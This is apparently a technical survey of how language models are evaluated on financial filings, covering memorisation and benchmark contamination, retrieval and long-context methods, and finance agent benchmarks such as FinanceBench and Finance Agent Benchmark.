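If a current model answered most FinanceBench questions correctly without the filings, its score wouldn't show where the answers came from. For a question about Boeing's costs, the model might have learned the figure from the many documents that repeat it, or it might have seen the question and its gold answer in training, which researchers call contamination. A model that also had the filing might have read the figure there. The answer is $63,078 million in every case, so it gets the same grade.

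An open-book test should measure reading. But memory raises the score too, because a model can fall back on it when the search returns the wrong passages. If a system can answer a share *a* of the questions from the documents, and the model has a chance *m* of answering each of the others from memory, then

open-book score = *a* + (1 − *a*)*m*

The table applies this to a search system that supplies the answer for half of the questions and to an oracle condition in which the model reads 85% of the answers correctly.

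| Chance of answering from memory | Closed book | With search | Oracle | Gap | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 55% | 86.5% | 76.5 points | 59% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 94% | 34 points | 59% |

The search is equally good in both rows, but the model with the better memory scores 25 points higher when using the search. The share of the gap recovered corrects for this if the model uses its memory as readily without documents as with them. If the model with the 60% chance refused every closed-book question, it would score 0% on them, and the search would appear to recover 80/94, or 85%, of the gap.

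Contamination affects the arithmetic in the same way, but it helps only with the published questions. A model that has memorised Boeing's costs can use them to answer an analyst's own question, while one that has learned an answer key may do no better on the next filing. The wording of an answer sometimes reveals contamination. FinanceBench's answer on whether 3M is capital-intensive uses three ratios that another analyst might not have chosen, so a model that gave the same three without the filing would probably have been trained on the gold answer.

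### Figures that models recall well

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for market and economic figures by name and date, without giving it any documents. Over 8,488 trading days before the model's cutoff in October 2023, its closing values for the S&P 500 were off by 0.61% on average. For later days the average error was 16.9%, and the model declined to answer for about one day in six. Its average error on the US unemployment rate rose from 0.03 percentage points before the cutoff to 0.26 after it. Such a sharp change at the cutoff is hard to explain except by recall.

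Hints in the prompt can hide the difference in accuracy before and after the cutoff. When the researchers supplied the index's two previous closing values, the average error was small both before the cutoff (0.50%) and after it (0.64%), because an index rarely moves far in a day. But GPT-4o correctly identified whether the index had risen or fallen on 81% of days before the cutoff and only 54% of days after it. A test with a generous error tolerance could therefore count extrapolated values as recalled ones.

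For *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote FinLeak-Bench, a set of 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. One asks for the closing price of NVIDIA's shares on March 15, 2022. Averaged across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3, scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how events affected shares. These scores include partial credit, with a full point for a price within 1% of the true one and half a point for a price within 3%. The researchers did not ask the same kinds of question about dates after the cutoff, so this is weaker evidence of recall than the results for the S&P 500.

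Newer models have also memorised market data. For *NumLeak*, Kotawala (2026) asked four models in May 2026 for the US stock market's return in particular months, minus the interest on safe short-term debt. Claude Opus 4.7 came within 0.25 percentage points of the correct figure on 60% of its attempts, GPT-5.4 on 48%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 35% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 12%. No model came that close more than 15% of the time on any of five less famous series from the same public data library, such as the difference in returns between small and large companies.

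In the *MacroLens* closing-price test, by contrast, no model got more than 8.5% of the prices right. The researchers conclude that they have no evidence of memorised prices, but four of the five models declined at least 93% of the questions. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, which often helps models recall stored facts. The test therefore shows that the models did not readily produce these prices, but it is much weaker evidence of what their weights contain.

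### Dates and repetition

The MacroLens prices belong to small companies and date from September 2024 to June 2025. MacroLens reports that this period overlaps with the models' training data, so the training cutoff alone doesn't explain the low scores. The scores may also be low because few news stories and web pages give a small company's share price on a given day, while thousands repeat the level of the S&P 500.

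Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the month-end share prices of individual companies, which they sorted into five groups by market value. The results show the effects of both company size and date. The table gives the average error on the questions the model answered.

| Companies by market value | 1990 to September 2023 | 2014 to September 2023 | October 2023 to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
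| Largest fifth | 11.3% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Second largest | 14.2% | 4.8% | 23.5% |
| Middle | 17.1% | 6.5% | 39.2% |
| Second smallest | 19.2% | 10.2% | 46.1% |
| Smallest fifth | 24.7% | 15.2% | 97.8% |

In both periods before the cutoff, the error grows steadily as companies get smaller, much as Shah and colleagues found for revenue. This still doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because small companies' share prices also move more and are harder to guess.

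Kotawala tested the effect of repetition by training a small open model on an invented series of monthly values. When the training text contained each value once, the model ranked the true value above the alternatives for 13% of the months, no better than chance. This rose to 67% with five mentions and 93% with twenty. Training passed over the text eight times, so the model saw each mention eight times. When the model ranked a wrong value first, that value usually belonged to a neighbouring month, an error that resembles reading the wrong column of an income statement.

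This kind of added training differs from the way developers build a large model, so the counts don't apply to large models, though the general pattern probably does. Boeing's total revenue is more like an index level, and a figure in its lease note is more like a small company's share price. High scores on market data therefore don't show that models have memorised 10-Ks.

### Using filings newer than the cutoff

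A model can't have memorised a figure first published after its training ended. The 537 expert-written questions in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) focus mainly on documents from 2024 or later, after most models' cutoffs at the time. This protection weakens as developers train new models, a problem Wang and colleagues also acknowledge in BigFinanceBench. Newer filings, such as the 2026 ones in Nandula's Filing-Evidence, restore it temporarily.

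Stated cutoffs are also unreliable. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, uses only exams held after every reported cutoff, but it still doesn't claim to be free of contamination. Most developers report no cutoff, those that do define it in different ways, and later training stages may use newer data.

A new 10-K also contains old numbers, so a model could answer questions about the earlier years in its income statement from memory. Even the new year's figures may be partly predictable. In Li, Wan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly answered 31% of questions about earnings-per-share figures from after its cutoff. Testers therefore still need a closed-book run on a clean set of filings to measure how much a model can guess.

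Lopez-Lira and colleagues show why similar scores on an older test and a few added recent questions don't prove that memory played no part, although some researchers treat them as proof. With 40 recent questions, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so memory could add 10 points to the score on the older test without anyone noticing.

### Keeping the questions private

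Researchers can also withhold the questions, as Spörer did with a set about annual reports until the set was published. This protects against leaked answers but not against remembered figures, because the companies' reports are public. It also protects less each time someone tests a commercial model, since the questions have to go to the developer's servers.

If a model does much better on a test set's published questions than on equally hard private ones, contamination is the likely reason. FinanceBench could support this comparison because most of its questions, including thousands from the same templates as the published ones, remain unpublished.

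### Changing the figures in the document

Changing a number in the document shows whether a model is reading the answer or remembering it. A model that reads gives the new number, while one that remembers the fact or the gold answer gives the old one. Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, made this change for 100 questions about SEC filings. The models gave the changed figure 99.7% of the time, and 99.5% when the original figure also appeared in the evidence as a decoy.

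This is strong evidence that models use a figure they can see. However, the models declined to answer when they had no evidence, so they may not have known the original figures well. A tougher test would alter figures that the same models had recalled correctly.

Altering a filing convincingly is hard because its numbers depend on each other. Raising Boeing's cost of products by $1 billion would also require changing its total costs, operating loss and net loss, among other figures. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) avoided this problem by inserting invented facts, such as a lawsuit settlement or a limit in a loan agreement, into the annual reports of twelve US companies. The researchers checked each fact against the whole filing and discarded any that would have required a second edit. This method works for a self-contained risk but not for revenue, which appears throughout a 10-K.

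Larger models may also detect the change. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), some models reported the altered value, added the value they had memorised and warned that the source looked wrong. No model with fewer than 7 billion parameters did this, but one with 14 billion did so in a quarter of cases. Such a warning would be useful to an analyst, but the original scoring rule discarded these replies as undetermined. A test that does this leaves out cases in which a model uses both its memory and the source.

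### Memory and judgement

A model that copies figures correctly could still be influenced by its memory when it interprets a filing. Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider it mostly safe to ask a model to extract a reported number, but not to ask it to pick out "important" risks. A model asked for the main risks in Silicon Valley Bank's annual report for 2022 may choose differently because it has learned that the bank failed in March 2023.

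Li, Zeng and colleagues tested five trading agents that used GPT-4o by changing the prices, news and other data they received. The agents kept 69% to 82% of their predictions. The researchers see this as evidence that the agents were repeating what they had memorised about the past. That may be right, but some of the changes to the data may not have justified a new prediction, and the experiment has no benchmark for how many predictions should have changed.

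Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *The Analyst in the Prompt*, studied a different influence on a model's judgement, the investor role it is told to play. The "memory" in the paper's subtitle is a stored profile of the user, not what a model remembers about a company. The researchers gave twelve models passages from 3,575 annual and quarterly reports, told them to act as a particular kind of investor, and asked for a neutral score from −1 (bad for investors) to +1 (good). Given the same eight passages from a Coca-Cola report, one model gave +0.20 as a long-term investor and −0.30 as a short seller, who bets on falling prices.

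Hiding the company's identity left at least 97% of the role's effect in place, so that effect does not seem to depend on recognising the company. A model's memory of the company could still affect its scores, though. The researchers measured differences between roles on the same filing, and a memory that raised every score equally would not change those differences.

Removing a company's name may not stop a model from identifying the company either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. GPT-4o still identified the company in all 74 Apple calls, in 66% of calls by large companies and in 31% of calls by small ones. Whether a model's knowledge of a company affects its judgement of the company's filing therefore remains largely untested.

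Language models, at least small ones, don't need memorised facts to answer questions about a supplied text well. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained models on general text with most names replaced by placeholders. The models could recall almost nothing about real people or places. Yet one answered 57% of questions about supplied passages correctly, compared with 50% for an otherwise identical model trained on the original text.

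### A closed-book run as a leak detector

The simplest check is to ask the benchmark's questions without the documents. A high score is a clear warning that an open-book result may partly reflect memory, but a low score is only weak evidence against memorisation, because a model can fail or decline to give an answer it knows. In Kotawala's experiment, one model ranked the true value first for 29 of 30 months but wrote it for only 5 when asked. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally answered every question about market returns, but answered none after a mild one-line instruction not to.

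Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't rule out memorisation. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing it had learned about the years after 2010. When this instruction appeared only in the system prompt (the standing instructions), the model still judged correctly in 98% of later quarters whether US economic growth was above 2.5%. When the user's message repeated it, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and did worse on the rest. It may have withheld figures it could still recall.

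A high closed-book score also doesn't show whether the model learned the facts or was trained on the test questions. Researchers could check by writing new questions about other lines on the same pages. If a model can give Boeing's costs for 2022 because it learned the income statement, it should also be able to give the company's research spending. If it does well only on the published questions, they were probably in its training data.

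### What a high FinanceBench score now means

GPT-4-Turbo came out before the public questions went online in November 2023, so contamination with the published set can't explain its scores. The questions have now been public for years, and current models may have been trained on them. A score of 95% today would show that a system can produce acceptable answers to these questions, but not that it can find and read the same kind of information in a new filing. Showing that would require fresh questions or altered documents.

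The set is still useful for comparing two search methods with the same model, especially alongside a closed-book run, because the model's memory is the same in both cases. But a high closed-book score would leave less room for the methods to differ. Low scores are also still informative, because contamination can't explain why a system fails questions whose answers have been public for three years.

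Developers can also fit the software around a model to the test, even if the model has never seen it. *Bad Genius* used some of the 150 questions to improve its system and kept 45 for a final check. This guards against tuning the system to the final questions, but GPT-5.4, the model inside it, may already have learned about them. With only 45 questions, a score of 80% also has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

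## Retrieval and long context: supplying the filing

A model that doesn't remember PepsiCo's accounts can still work out the company's depreciation and amortisation as a share of revenue if it has the income statement and the cash flow statement from the 2021 annual report. A search program has to find those two pages, or the user has to put the whole report in the prompt. An open-book score therefore depends on how the text reaches the model as well as on the model.

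### One question through a search system

Spörer tested twenty models on annual reports in a benchmark called Financial Touchstone, using a deliberately simple search system. The system would split PepsiCo's report into chunks of 1,000 tokens. Each chunk repeats the last 200 tokens of the one before, so a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk usually appears whole in the next. The vector store then ranks the chunks by similarity to the question, and the main model answers from the top five.

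A new chunk starts every 800 tokens. Spörer's reports average about 168,000 tokens, or roughly 210 chunks each. The model receives five of these chunks, which hold about 3% of the text.

For the PepsiCo question, the five results the store returns must include both statements. If it returned the note on intangible assets instead of the cash flow statement, a model that relied on the note would answer 0.1% instead of 3.4%, while one that detected the missing statement would decline to answer. Both responses would count as failures even though the search caused them, so researchers measure the search separately.

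### Recall at k and mean reciprocal rank

Recall at *k* is the share of the relevant chunks that appear among the first *k* results, averaged over all questions. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how soon the first relevant chunk appears. If it is in position *r*, the question scores 1/*r*, and MRR is the average of these scores. Here is an invented example with three questions:

| Question | Positions of the relevant chunks | Recall at 5 | Reciprocal rank |
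|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's revenue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PepsiCo's ratio | 2 and 9 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A figure in a lease note | 8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Average | | 50% | 0.54 |

MRR ignores every relevant chunk after the first, so PepsiCo's ratio would score 1/2 even if the second statement were in position 200.

Researchers also define recall in different ways. *Rethinking Retrieval* (Lumer, Melich and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition above. The formula in *Fin-RATE* counts a question as a success if any relevant chunk is retrieved. This would raise the example's recall to 67%, even though the model still couldn't answer the PepsiCo question.

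However, the recall scores published in *Fin-RATE* can't come from that formula. For questions that compare companies, one search method put a relevant chunk first 3.08% of the time, but its recall at 1 is 0.73%. The two numbers would be equal under the "any chunk" rule. The published scores must be the share of relevant chunks that the search retrieved, as in the table above.

### Why filings are hard to search

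Similarity search works best when the right passage is the only one on its subject. This is rarely true of filings, because companies repeat much of their wording every year and borrow standard legal language from each other. *FinSAgent* gives an example from Zeekr, a Chinese electric car maker. When asked about the company's main risks, one system ranked general passages on Chinese listing rules and data regulation above those on Zeekr's own problems, such as its dependence on sales in China. Both kinds of passage are about risk, so similarity to the question does little to distinguish them.

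Splitting a report can also separate figures from their headings, and Spörer notes that cash flow figures often run over several pages.

Questions that need several passages are harder still. If a search finds each relevant chunk 70% of the time, independently of the others, it finds both of PepsiCo's statements 49% of the time.

These problems help explain why GPT-4-Turbo's FinanceBench score fell from 50% with one store per filing to 19% with a shared store, and Llama2's from 41% to 19%. Islam and colleagues used the same database software and embedding model for both kinds of store, so the main difference was how many other documents were in the store with the right passage.

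Broken tables and scattered answers affect both kinds of store, and probably explain much of the gap between using one store per filing and putting the whole filing in the prompt (79%). Results fall further with the shared store, most likely because of near-duplicates. The search then has to distinguish Boeing's 2022 income statement from those in about 270 other annual reports, including Boeing's own for other years.

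With the worse search, GPT-4-Turbo mainly declined more questions, while Llama2's wrong answers rose from 81 to 104. GPT-4-Turbo probably detected more of the passages that were about the wrong company or year.

### How many failures come from the search

Spörer published Financial Touchstone in 2025 and updated it in August 2026. It now covers 495 reports. Nearly every report has the same six questions, on revenue, revenue growth, cash flows, key financial figures, business segments and the company's legal form. A model grades the answers.

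The five chunks were insufficient for 575 of the 2,967 questions (19%), and those questions accounted for 48.9% of all the models' failures. Better search wouldn't have prevented all of these failures, because models also make mistakes when they have the right text. If the 575 questions were otherwise no harder than the rest, a perfect search would have raised average accuracy from about 65% to 78% and removed about 37% of all failures. That gain of about 13 points is somewhat larger than the gain of about 9 points from replacing an average model with the best one, Claude Opus 4.6.

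Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88.4% of questions correctly when the chunks were sufficient, compared with a human baseline of 82.8%. But the human annotators had to find the information themselves, and their score includes the times they failed to. Claude answered roughly 12.5% of the questions with insufficient chunks correctly, so its score on all the questions was about

(2,392 × 88.4% + 575 × 12.5%) / 2,967 = 74%

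On this measure the humans did better, though they worked under good conditions, with no time pressure and instructions to double-check everything.

The human baseline also dates from the first version of the benchmark, before Spörer reworded the questions and tightened the grading. These changes may affect scores a lot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.6% on the first version, according to the University of St. Gallen's *New Benchmark shows* (2025), but 76.6% on the update.

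Some of the remaining errors are debatable too. Only two of the twenty models gave the expected answer about Unilever's business segments in 2021. That answer lists five areas the company had chosen for growth, such as skin care and plant-based foods. Most models confused these with Unilever's three reporting segments, which are what accountants normally mean by "segments".

### Questions that need several filings

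*Fin-RATE* has 2,500 questions about single passages, 2,500 about one company over several years and 2,500 that compare companies. The searches run over 15,311 chunks from the filings of 43 companies. The table gives the best search result for each kind and the share of questions that GPT-5 and human experts answered correctly.

| | One passage | Across years | Across companies |
|---|---|---|---|
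| Relevant chunks per question | 1 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Recall at 10, best search method | 45% | 44% | 10% |
| GPT-5, given the relevant chunks | 43% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5, given the top five search results | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| Human experts | 92% | 86% | 83% |

The two GPT-5 rows aren't perfectly comparable because the model could also search the web when it received the relevant chunks. The tests with search results used 500 questions of each kind and left out questions that needed more than five chunks.

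*Fin-RATE* concludes that search is the main bottleneck. This fits the questions comparing companies, where GPT-5 lost three-quarters of its accuracy when it had to rely on search results, and the search returned no relevant chunk for three-quarters of the questions. On questions about one passage, however, GPT-5 failed to give a fully correct answer 57% of the time even with the right text, and relying on search raised that rate by only 17 points. Many of the failures with the right text were incomplete answers rather than wrong ones.

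The best search method also depends on the question. BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight, found evidence from the right year for 94.3% of the questions that span years. An embedding model trained on financial text did so for 74.7%. A year such as "2021" is a distinctive word but has little effect on a passage's overall meaning. For questions that compare companies, which may describe the same thing in different words, the embedding model found evidence on several companies in 23.8% of cases and BM25 in 10.4%.

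Combining the two methods often worked worse than using either alone. Their top results had almost no passages in common, so averaging the rankings mostly mixed good results from one method with poor results from the other.

### Better ways to search

The simplest remedy for near-duplicates is to label each chunk with its company and period, and search only the chunks with the right labels. This gives a shared database much of the advantage of a separate store for each filing. *FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels. Ma, Tai and colleagues warn that a model may still mix up periods or companies when it has relevant evidence, so they also give it written rules. On 114 difficult questions, removing the rule about matching periods lowered the average score from 4.55 to 4.21 out of 5, the largest drop among the four rules they tested.

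Another remedy is reranking. An embedding model processes each chunk before anyone has asked a question, so it can't take the question into account. A reranker processes the question and a chunk together and scores the pair. This takes too long for a whole database but is practical for the first few results. Lumer and colleagues tested reranking on 50 questions, with a database of 1,200 filings. Reranking the first ten chunks and keeping five raised MRR from 0.16 to 0.75 and recall at 5 from 50% to 100%, and added about 1.8 seconds per search.

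The size of that improvement is uncertain. When the researchers reranked ten chunks and kept all ten, MRR was 0.63, although keeping more chunks shouldn't change the position of the first relevant one. The model in this system writes its own search queries, so the difference may come from changes in their wording between runs. Spörer tried reranking and passing ten chunks to the model instead of five, and saw too little improvement to justify the extra computation.

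A system can repair tables broken across chunks by adding the neighbouring chunks to each chunk it retrieves. Lumer and colleagues added two chunks on either side, and a model judge preferred the resulting answers 65% of the time. The test had 50 questions, so this result is only just enough to rule out chance.

#### Searching by table of contents

Some systems retrieve passages without embeddings. A model reads each filing and builds a tree of its sections and subsections, with page numbers and sometimes summaries. To answer a question, the model picks the most promising branches and reads those pages, much as a person would use a table of contents. This keeps tables and their headings together, and it should suit 10-Ks because they all follow the same order of topics.

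Lumer and colleagues compared a tree system with vector search on 75 questions, and the judge preferred the answers from vector search 68% of the time. The judge also considered clarity, conciseness and style, so the 68% isn't an accuracy score. The researchers mention only two unanswered questions and two wrong answers from the tree system, so many of the preferences may have had little to do with wrong figures.

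Building a tree with GPT-4o cost $0.97 per 10-K without summaries and $6.12 with them. The paper's discussion gives $30.62 per 10-K, but the token counts show that this is the total for five filings.

A more elaborate method, GraphRAG, has a model extract the facts in a report and the links between them, then summarise groups of related facts. The University of St. Gallen reports that GraphRAG raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on annual reports by 2.1 percentage points but raised its hallucination rate by 6.1 points. Most analysts would probably reject that tradeoff, because a model-written summary can introduce errors that the filing doesn't contain.

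### Putting the whole filing in the prompt

Long context avoids all of these problems within a filing, because the prompt contains every table, header and note. In 2023, however, Islam and colleagues had to truncate the longest filings at 95,000 to 100,000 tokens. *AgenticRAG* reports that the 84 documents behind the public questions average about 116,000 tokens, so a filing of average length would have lost around a sixth of its text. Islam and colleagues say that nearly all the questions concern the earlier parts of the documents, so the truncation probably had little effect on the scores. In Boeing's 10-K, for example, the financial statements come before the middle, and truncation would mostly have removed notes and exhibits.

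The order of the prompt mattered much more. GPT-4-Turbo answered 78% of the questions correctly when the filing came first and the question last, but only 25% when the question came first. Claude 2 fell from 76% to 37%. Islam and colleagues suggest that the models lost track of the question while processing thousands of tokens. The oracle condition supports this explanation, because GPT-4-Turbo did slightly better with the question first when it had only one or a few pages to read.

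Changing the order of the prompt, without changing the information in it, moved GPT-4-Turbo's score by 53 points, more than the difference between the two kinds of vector store. With the question first, the model did much worse with the whole filing than with a few chunks retrieved from it. Comparisons of long context with retrieval therefore need to account for prompt order.

#### What larger context windows have changed

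Some models can now take in more than a million tokens, enough for about eight filings of average length, so most 10-Ks no longer have to be truncated. But the 84 documents used for FinanceBench's public questions contain nearly 10 million tokens, and an investment firm may have thousands of filings. Unless the user supplies the right document, the system still has to search for it.

Cost also limits the use of long context. In 2023, Islam and colleagues considered long context too slow and expensive for most businesses. More recent figures come from VectifyAI, which makes the tree-search product PageIndex and so has an interest in making long context look expensive. With GPT-5.6-Sol, putting a whole PDF in the prompt cost 2.1 times as much per question as tree search for a 52-page document, 7.8 times for 198 pages and 16.6 times for 420 pages. An 805-page document didn't fit in the prompt.

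These ratios rise by about 0.04 per page, so a tree search cost roughly as much as reading 25 pages. For a filing of 140 pages, about the average in FinanceBench, long context would cost between five and six times as much as a tree search. The comparison leaves out prompt caching, a discount for reusing the same text in several prompts. It could save an analyst who asks ten questions in a row about one 10-K a considerable amount.

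A text that fits in the context window may still be too long for the model to use well. *Multi-Reranker* (2024), an entry in a competition on searching financial documents, reports clearly worse answers when prompts exceeded 32,000 tokens. Its system therefore split longer prompts in half and merged the two answers. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the problem may remain. In *FinSAgent*, a model with the full 10-K in its prompt answered only 64 of 143 FinanceBench questions (45%) fully correctly.

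The *FinSAgent* score doesn't mean long context has got worse since GPT-4-Turbo's 79%, because it comes from a model judge using a five-point scale. The grading also seems to have been strict, since no system averaged more than 3.6 points. On this test, long context averaged 2.98, well above basic vector search (2.21) but below *FinSAgent*'s own system, which scored between 3.29 and 3.59 depending on the model. Long context's advantage over basic search matches the result from 2023.

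### FinanceBench scores since 2023

Several groups have reported much higher open-book scores on the 150 public questions than Islam and colleagues did.

| Set-up | Correct | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo with the whole filing, 2023 | 79% | Islam and colleagues |
| Databricks, up to 64,000 tokens of context | 75% | Wizwand |
| OODA, repeated searches | 82% | Wizwand |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with search tools | 91.8% | *AgenticRAG* |
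| GPT-5-mini with search tools | 92% | *AgenticRAG* |
| GPT-5-mini in the oracle condition | 94% | *AgenticRAG* |
| Mafin2.5, tree search | 98.7% | VectifyAI |

The scores for Databricks and OODA are second-hand, and so less reliable than the others. They come from Wizwand's leaderboard *Question Answering on FinanceBench N=150*, where every entry is dated May 2026, even the closed-book score of 9% from 2023. Wizwand probably took these scores from comparison tables in newer papers.

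The papers behind these two entries do describe how the systems work. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), from the software company Databricks, gives the model a set of passages followed by the question, and instructs it to answer from its own knowledge if no passage is relevant. A correct answer may therefore come from memory.

*Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* applies a decision-making cycle called OODA ("observe, orient, decide, act") to search. The system breaks a hard question into simpler ones, searches for the answer to each and checks that the results are consistent. For the PepsiCo question, it could look for revenue, then for depreciation and amortisation, and then divide. This helps when an answer is spread over several statements, because each search needs to find only one statement.

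*AgenticRAG*, from Microsoft, provides the most useful comparison because it tested the same model with and without search. GPT-5-mini answered 138 of the 150 questions correctly (92%) when it could search the filings and open them itself, and 141 (94%) when it was given the right pages. The three-question difference is too small to show that searching lowered its accuracy. The paper gives no closed-book score, so the gap between answering from memory and answering with the right pages is unknown, but the share of it that search recovered varies little with the score assumed. If GPT-5-mini could answer none of the questions from memory, search recovered 92 of 94 percentage points, or 98% of the gap. If it could answer 60%, search recovered 32 of 34 points, or 94%.

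The paper also reports that this was 3.8 times as accurate as "traditional RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation, or answering from search results), which scored 24.24%. That comparison is less reliable because no whole number of correct answers out of 150 gives 24.24%, so the baseline may have been tested on a different number of questions.

*AgenticRAG* used an average of 114,800 tokens per FinanceBench question to reach its high score, counting the model's reasoning and everything it read. This is almost exactly the length of an average filing. The system had to find the right document among 84, which long context can't do, but it didn't save much reading compared with supplying the whole filing.

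VectifyAI reports that its Mafin2.5 system scored 98.7% with all the filings in one database, getting only two questions wrong, whether it used GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. Both models are older than GPT-5-mini, yet with Mafin2.5 each got seven more questions right than GPT-5-mini did in the oracle condition, where it was given the correct pages. Better search can't easily explain this gap, because GPT-5-mini didn't have to search.

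Grading probably explains part of the difference. VectifyAI relied on human experts when it considered a question ambiguous or invalid, or thought it had several valid answers. This is reasonable because FinanceBench does contain such questions, but it means the company was judging disputed answers from its own product. VectifyAI has published its evaluation code and the human judgements, so others can check them.

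Automatic grading can be generous too. *RIT-RAG* (2026), another tree-search system, has its FinanceBench judge treat 1.2 and 1.23 as similar, although they differ by more than 2%, and accept an answer that contains the gold answer along with other material. A model that gave both $63,078 million and $63,106 million for Boeing's costs could therefore get full marks. Because grading rules differ this much, a lead of a few points between two papers is very weak evidence of which system is better at finding and reading a 10-K.

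## Agents that search for filings themselves

FinanceBench's open-book set-ups supply the filings, though the model may have to search dozens of them for the right page. Analysts' questions usually come without documents. One example question in *Finance Agent v1.1*, a test from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, is how Netflix's purchases of its own shares changed between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024.

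An agent, which is a model that works in steps and chooses its own tools, has to work out which filings cover those quarters, find them, and locate the table of share purchases in each. Netflix lists the purchases by month, so the agent then has to add them up:

Q4 2023: 287,360 + 2,708,477 + 2,481,771 = 5,477,608 shares

Q4 2024: 519,883 + 457,732 + 188,212 = 1,165,827 shares

Change: (1,165,827 − 5,477,608) / 5,477,608 = −78.7%

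The agent also has to decide when to stop. It could answer too early, using a news story from its first search, or keep searching until it runs out of steps.

### The Finance Agent Benchmark

Researchers at Vals AI and Stanford University published the *Finance Agent Benchmark* in August 2025. Finance professionals wrote its 537 questions, which fall into nine categories.

| Category | Example | Questions |
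|---|---|---|
| Quantitative retrieval | Salesforce's revenue for one quarter | 102 |
| Qualitative retrieval | Microsoft's products and business model | 97 |
| Numerical reasoning | The share of Amazon's revenue from cloud computing | 83 |
| Complex retrieval | Viking Therapeutics' latest capital raise | 29 |
| Adjustments | Lemonade's adjusted EBITDA for 2024 | 43 |
| Beat or miss | Lam Research's revenue compared with its own forecasts | 69 |
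| Trends | The region where Airbnb's revenue grew most | 33 |
| Financial modelling | How much Amazon could spend on acquisitions | 47 |
| Market analysis | Revenue growth at five large technology companies | 34 |

The software around the model, called a harness, gave it four tools. One searched Google. Another searched EDGAR and returned a list of filings without their text. The third saved the text of a web page, and the fourth put all or part of a saved text into a prompt, so the model decided how much of a 10-K to read. The harness also gave the model the date, because models otherwise tended to guess it, sometimes wrongly.

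The researchers split each expert answer into separate points for grading. The answer to a question about Carvana, a used-car dealer, has five points: its gross profit per car in 2019 and in 2024, the yearly growth rate, and two reasons for the increase. A language model then checks the reply for each point and for anything that contradicts the expert's answer. The reply has to pass every check, so a reply with all three numbers but only one reason gets no credit.

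OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 46.8%, when the nine categories were weighted equally. More than half of the questions are in the first three categories, which the researchers rate as easy. Counting every question equally, o3 answered 51.4% correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 52.0%.

Some weaker models used the tools badly. Llama 4 Maverick made fewer than two tool calls per question, tried to read documents that didn't exist, and scored 3.1%. GPT-4o Mini made about 25 calls per question, often repeating one that had just failed, and scored 10.8%.

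On average, o3 took about three minutes and cost $3.79 per question, compared with 17 minutes and $25.66 for a human expert. That comparison leaves out the time needed to check o3's answers.

### Scores from different versions

By May 2026, the top score was 64.37%, from Claude Opus 4.7 on version 1.1. But Vals AI had also changed the test. Finance experts had rechecked the data, and many questions now gave fixed dates instead of phrases such as "current year". The harness used a different web search tool and had clearer instructions on rounding. The new judge graded each answer three times and took the most common verdict. The published scores also covered only the 337 private test questions. Some of the 18-point rise since 2025 may therefore come from clearer questions and more consistent grading.

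The current version is 2.1. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, these were the leading scores on November 19, 2026, along with the score of a much cheaper model in sixth place:

| Model | Accuracy | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% | $4.83 | 3.5 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 68.56% | $5.85 | 20.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% | $8.91 | 33 minutes |
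| Inkling 2 Small | 67.54% | $0.18 | 5 minutes |

If version 2.1 has about as many questions as version 1.1's test set, each score has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so the scores don't reliably rank these four. The difference in cost is much clearer.

The scores of 46.8%, 64.37% and 69.47% aren't directly comparable. The rise from 64.37% to 69.47% probably understates the progress, because version 2 seems to have harder questions. Zhang and colleagues sorted its 27 public questions by difficulty and report that experts took a median of 20 minutes on the easiest quarter and 60 minutes on the hardest, while the original questions took 17 minutes on average. Other papers may also use different sets of questions. *FinNextAssist* (2026), for example, uses only the 50 public questions from version 1.1.

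### Models with and without search

*FINSEARCHCOMP* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gained by searching, which the scores above don't show. It used 635 questions of three kinds. The table gives the average gain for four models.

| Kind of question | Example | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|
| Current data | IBM's latest closing share price | 40.8 points |
| Simple historical look-up | Starbucks' total assets on September 27, 2020 | 29.0 points |
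| Complex historical question | The month since 2010 in which the S&P 500 rose most | 8.1 points |

Without search, models scored zero or close to it on questions about current data, which is newer than their training data. Simple look-up questions are more like questions about a 10-K. On the look-up questions about markets outside China, eight models scored between 2.5% and 23.5% without search. With search, Grok 4 scored 68.1%, close to the 73.3% scored by finance experts who also had search tools.

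Some of the models with search were consumer web apps, which may differ from the plain versions in other ways, so these gains can't be attributed to search alone. The gain on complex questions was small, probably because of the kind of data they need. The S&P 500 question, for example, covers 184 months and is much easier to answer from a database than from a series of web pages.

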